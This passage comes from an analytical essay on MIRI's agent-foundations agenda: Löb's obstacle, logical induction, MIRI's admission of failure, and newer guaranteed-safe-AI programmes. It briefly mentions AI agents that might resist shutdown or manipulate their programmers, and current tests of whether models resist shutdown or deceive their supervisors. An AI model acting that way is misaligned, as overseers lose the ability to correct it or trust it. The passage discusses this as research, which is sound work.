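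$$\Box\varphi \to \varphi$$

for every statement φ about the safety of an action.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that *T* can't provide this. If *T* proves □φ → φ, it already proves φ. The proof uses a self-referential sentence *L* that means "if *T* proves *L*, then φ".

1. If *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then φ", because that is what *L* means. *T* can also verify that it has proved *L*. Putting these together, *T* proves φ. So □*L* → □φ, and *T* can carry out this reasoning.
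2. Now assume that *T* proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □*L* → φ.
3. That is exactly what *L* means, so *T* has proved *L*.
4. *T* can verify this proof too, which gives □*L*. By step 2, φ follows.

If *T* trusted all its own proofs, it would prove every φ, including "0 = 1". An agent that trusted its successor in this way could prove any action safe, including disastrous ones.

One way around the problem is to start with stronger axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor then has to be weaker than its parent, so an agent that starts 100 levels up runs out of levels after 100 successors. Yudkowsky was imagining a billion changes. The successors would also be worse at mathematics, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

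Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways around the obstacle, but both give the agent beliefs that nobody would want a real AI to have. In one, an agent's trust in its successor depends on a condition that the agent can verify for any particular number but can't prove for all numbers. These agents come to believe that standard set theory, on which most of modern mathematics rests, contains a contradiction. In the other, trust depends on an unknown number *k*, and each step of trust reduces *k* by one. The agent never learns what *k* is, though a mathematician outside the system can see that it may be as large as anyone likes.

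A sceptic might object to insisting on proof, since people can't prove that their own reasoning is sound and still train students who surpass them. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that practical AIs would have to use uncertain reasoning, but pointed out that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic versions of logic. Research on this has continued slowly. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents tile, but the 2025 paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

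### A market in theorems

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't worked out the digit would sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10 per cent. An AI trying to predict what a complicated program will do is in the same position.

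*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. Each day a slow theorem prover outputs more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

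The traders don't have to understand any mathematics. If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1. If the price of a statement keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader can buy low and sell high forever. Traders can't keep doing either with a logical inductor, so its prices have to settle down and become consistent with each other in the long run.

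Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of good properties from this one requirement. If the digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give each possible value of a digit far along in the expansion a probability of about 10 per cent. It learns to recognize patterns among theorems long before the prover proves them. It also has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, and treats its future beliefs as more reliable than its present ones.

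The last two properties are surprising, because self-reference usually causes trouble. For example, the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents" is true if the price is 40 cents, so everybody wants to buy, but false if the price is 60 cents, so everybody wants to sell. The team solved this by making traders adjust their orders gradually as the price changes, instead of switching suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents. This guarantees that a stable price exists.

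The team showed that logical inductors are possible by giving an algorithm for one. It lists every permitted trading strategy, gives each a budget, and combines them into one big trader, with smaller stakes for strategies further down the list. Each day it searches for prices that limit the big trader's gain, whatever turns out to be true. The limit is 50 cents on the first day and halves each day after that, so the big trader never makes more than $1 in total. No strategy on the list can win without limit, because the big trader would then do so too.

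This algorithm is far too slow to run, because it tries one set of prices after another and compares each with every combination of truth values. For 300 statements there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The guarantee is also very weak in practice, because the stakes shrink so fast. The 100th strategy on the list, with a budget of $1, gets a weight of 2<sup>−101</sup>. The proof only caps its winnings at about 8 × 10<sup>30</sup> dollars, so the market could take an extremely long time to correct for the pattern the strategy exploits.

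A better algorithm might be faster, but no logical inductor can have a computable formula for how long to wait until the price of a theorem comes within any chosen distance of $1. With such a formula, someone could take any statement and run two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a day on which the price was lower than the formula allows for a theorem. One of the searches would always succeed, so they could decide whether any statement is provable, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

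Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it with an ideal prediction method that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but many practical programs use its basic idea of combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones. The team suggested trying something similar with logical induction, using a narrow subject, very simple traders and approximate prices, and said nobody had yet tested whether this would work. Such a test would have been a fairly cheap way to address Dewey's main doubt, which was whether real AI systems could use the theory at all.

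### What stayed unsolved

In October 2016 Soares judged that the work was going well. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum for MIRI (2016), he recalled naming five big open problems the year before and saying he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He counted logical induction as serious progress on two of them, perhaps three. He had also set a benchmark he called very ambitious, which MIRI described in its fundraising appeal as "a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is an ideal agent that stands outside the world it acts on, and a naturalized version would be part of that world. MIRI did not announce one by the end of 2020.

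| Topic in the 2014 agenda | What researchers produced | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about logic | Logical induction | A version that a computer can usefully run |
| Trust in a smarter successor | Technical ways around Löb's theorem, and later some basic results for agents that maximize expected utility | A believable reasoner that can approve a smarter one |
| Decision theory | Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code | A general account of what would happen if a program chose differently |
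| An AI that is part of the world it studies | New frameworks, such as Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism | A full definition of the problem such an AI faces |
| An AI that accepts correction | Partial solutions to the shutdown problem | An agent with no reason to resist or manipulate its programmers |
| Learning what people value | Clearer statements of the problem | A definite account of what a person wants that survives changes in the AI's picture of the world |

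The two frameworks in the fourth row came late. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming in advance where the boundary between an agent and its surroundings lies. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false, which will probably be true of an AI because the world is much bigger than it is.

Progress on one topic did not always carry over to the next. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, strict logic allowed any conclusion to follow from its being false. An agent comparing its options has much the same problem, because it must work out what would follow from each option, and it will not take most of them. Garrabrant and colleagues had some hope that logical inductors would reason well about such cases but could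 not guarantee it. They also couldn't direct a logical inductor to think about one question rather than another.

MIRI made most of its progress on the parts of the problem furthest from human values, so its work hardly tested the step critics had doubted most, which was saying precisely what is good for humans. The logical induction result gave donors better reason to believe that MIRI's staff could do original mathematics, but it barely changed the case for believing that anyone could complete that step.

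### MIRI's own verdict

Somebody in the 2016 discussion asked the staff what would make them give up on MIRI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers, said he would probably do something different if the research wasn't moving fast enough, powerful AI seemed close, and steering the rest of the field looked too difficult. Soares said he might lose confidence if he learned that the research path was doomed and the team's skills weren't worth redirecting, or that universities and companies were doing all the important kinds of work. These are sensible conditions for stopping, but they had no dates or numbers, which left a lot to the staff's own judgement.

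In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to new research directions. Soares later described the part he was most excited about as an attempt to find practical foundations for a safe AI that did not rely on the usual methods of machine learning. The next year MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most of its results private, because it feared publishing them could help someone build an uncontrolled superintelligence. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness in AI. The policy may have been right, but it meant donors could see very little of what they were paying for while the budget was growing.

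In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. The work was also going too slowly for the time they thought was left. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for something new. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year. It held no formal winter fundraiser, partly because it wanted firmer plans before appealing to donors.

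Soares was describing the later, mostly private project, not the 2014 agenda. Garrabrant, Kosoy and others were still publishing work in the older tradition, and MIRI called some of it the most interesting public work of the year. Still, MIRI's leaders had chosen in 2017 to put most of their hopes in other work, which suggests they did not expect the agenda to be enough.

By 2024 MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. A member of its communications team wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". One reason was that Soares and Yudkowsky had both come to believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, according to a footnote in a discussion of the strategy. They thought humanity should first make people smarter, for example by copying minds into software, and let them solve the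 problem.

That is very close to what multifoliaterose recommended in 2010 and Wei Dai in 2012, when the institute was asking for money to work on the theory directly. This only partly vindicates the critics, because nobody has copied a mind either, and Soares and Yudkowsky may have needed to attempt a theory before they would change their views. In September 2025 the two published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

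### How does the theory compare with real AI?

MIRI did not expect AI systems to come to fit its theory without help. In 2016 it said that most of its work aimed at "seeding the field with ideas" that might lead researchers towards designs people could understand and align. Its staff worried that an AI's most capable reasoning would take place in parts that nobody had designed. The designers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year, understood how it searched through possible moves, but not how its trained network decided which moves were promising. MIRI expected that reasoning that people did not understand might dominate in more powerful systems.

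This describes today's leading AIs well, so MIRI was right about an important difficulty. But its remedy required AI developers to choose more transparent designs, and they instead chose the ones that worked best.

AI companies work very differently from a tiling agent, which proves that each successor is safe before building it. The companies train a new model, test it and then decide whether to release it. The current model may write much of the code, but nobody asks it to prove that the next one will have the same goals. Language models do have to handle uncertainty about logic and mathematics, but they learn to do this from examples and practice.

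No leading company is known to use logical inductors or tiling proofs to train or evaluate its models. Some of the agenda's questions have lasted better than its mathematics. Researchers now test whether AI models resist being shut down or deceive the people supervising them, behaviours the agenda studied under the topic of correction. They put models in realistic situations and observe what they do, without using theorems about shutdown buttons.

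Logicians have found more use for the work. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty and builds on it. But a donor who wanted safer AI was not paying for the work's use in logic.

### New bets on mathematical guarantees

Other people have since made larger bets on proving AI safe, and they have changed what they want to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, asks for three things:

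- a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world
- a specification of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can assess the network's output. This avoids the most unrealistic assumption in the tiling work, that the AI's own reasoning consists of proofs.

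The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. That would have funded the Singularity Institute for more than a hundred years at its 2011 rate of spending. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper" that lets a powerful AI do useful work, such as balancing an electricity grid, only within limits that people specify. The case for its feasibility is that AI can now help write the models and proofs, and that a safe electricity grid is much easier to specify than everything that is good for humans. The narrower goal makes success more likely, but a proof about a grid wouldn't protect anyone from an AI that somebody runs without a gatekeeper.

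The UK AI Security Institute took a broader approach with its Alignment Project. It launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private funders, and offered grants of up to £1 million. It invited work in mathematical fields such as complexity theory and game theory, as well as experiments on real models. This is closer to Krakovna's portfolio than to a bet on one theory, since the experiments could help even if the mathematics produces nothing useful. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, look for formal explanations, short of full proofs, of what neural networks do. They start with the kind of AI people build, which is the opposite of MIRI's approach in 2014.

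Self-modification is also a research topic again. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin argues that self-modifying programs could be required to supply a proof with each change, now that verification tools and language models have improved. Yudkowsky had wanted much the same requirement.

Critics of the new programmes mostly attack the model of the world. Andrew Dickson, for instance, argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe people, cities or even single cells completely enough for a proof about them to guarantee much. A little arithmetic shows how serious this is. Let ε be the proved limit on the probability of disaster if the model is accurate, and let *m* be the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The most that anyone can then promise is

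$$P(\text{disaster}) \le (1-m)\,\varepsilon + m.$$

If ε is one in a million and *m* is 1 per cent, the limit is just over 1 per cent. Improving the proof until ε is one in a billion barely lowers the limit, so any further safety has to come from a better model.

Supporters can reply that engineers already work like this. They prove things about simplified models of aircraft and add safety margins for whatever the models leave out. A verifier could also require a plan to be safe under many different models, and hand control to a simpler backup system when measurements stop matching the predictions. This reply is strong for power grids, where people know the physics and can measure what is happening, but much weaker for an AI that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a model of how it might persuade them to do something harmful.

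### What can hindsight show?

Nobody has found a complete theory of Friendliness, but that alone is weak evidence of who was right in 2011. Suppose a supporter gave the research a 20 per cent chance of success and a critic gave it 1 per cent, so they put the chance of failure at 80 and 99 per cent. Someone who started out trusting them equally should now trust the critic only a little more, by about 55 to 45. Failure would count much more against a supporter who had promised a 90 per cent chance of success, because the same calculation would give 91 to 9. A donor who thought success was valuable enough to justify giving at a 2 per cent chance already expected to lose the money.

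Smaller predictions are more useful evidence. Logical induction came sooner than Soares had dared to hope, which supports the view that capable people could turn vague problems into theorems. The hope that AI researchers would use MIRI's ideas to design their systems largely failed. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted whether the theory would suit deep learning, and those doubts held up better. The advisers deserve credit for raising them when MIRI could still have answered with an example of the theory improving a real neural network.

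The funding decisions also have to be judged separately. In 2011 almost the entire field cost about $500,000 a year to support, and nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. In 2020 MIRI alone cost about 15 times as much, deep learning was far ahead of rival approaches, and most of the research was secret. The case for the earlier gifts was stronger, although the later ones came after MIRI's best theorem. Someone can think the 2020 grant was a mistake without thinking Jaan Tallinn was wrong to support the institute ten years earlier.

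A good interim result can also mislead. In the comments on the 2016 fundraising appeal, someone who found the evidence for MIRI thin bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. The commenter lost and wrote, "I am wiser, albeit poorer". But the bet depended on a funder's opinion and couldn't show whether the research would make AI safer. By the end of 2020, MIRI had given up most of its hope for its main project.

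Supporters often point out that MIRI also trained researchers and helped to persuade people that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. These benefits count in favour of the original decision because donors could have expected them. The institute's early fellows programme existed to bring people in, and in 2016 MIRI listed the growth of a research community as the first step towards a good outcome. Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris, who both worked there in 2020, have since led research on the safety of neural networks, at Anthropic and Redwood Research respectively. MIRI's researchers also discovered during the pandemic that they worked surprisingly well in the countryside. That may have been valuable, but it doesn't count in favour of donating in 2011, because donors could not have expected it.

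Even the intended benefits count only to the extent that the money caused them. Some of these researchers would have found the subject anyway once deep learning began to succeed. Foreseeable harms count too. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became one of their first investors. Multifoliaterose had warned that year that the institute's work might have unintended effects of this kind. DeepMind went on to speed up AI and to employ many safety researchers, so it is hard to say whether the introduction did more good or harm.

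The supporters' best argument in 2010 was that only research could show whether the theory was feasible, and the results are disappointing on this point. After tens of millions of dollars of spending, Soares couldn't tell whether MIRI's main project had failed because of its staff, its subject or its theory. Another team might succeed with the same ideas if the staff were at fault, but should try different ones if the theory was. The secrecy made the cause harder to find, because outsiders who might have worked it out had very little to examine.
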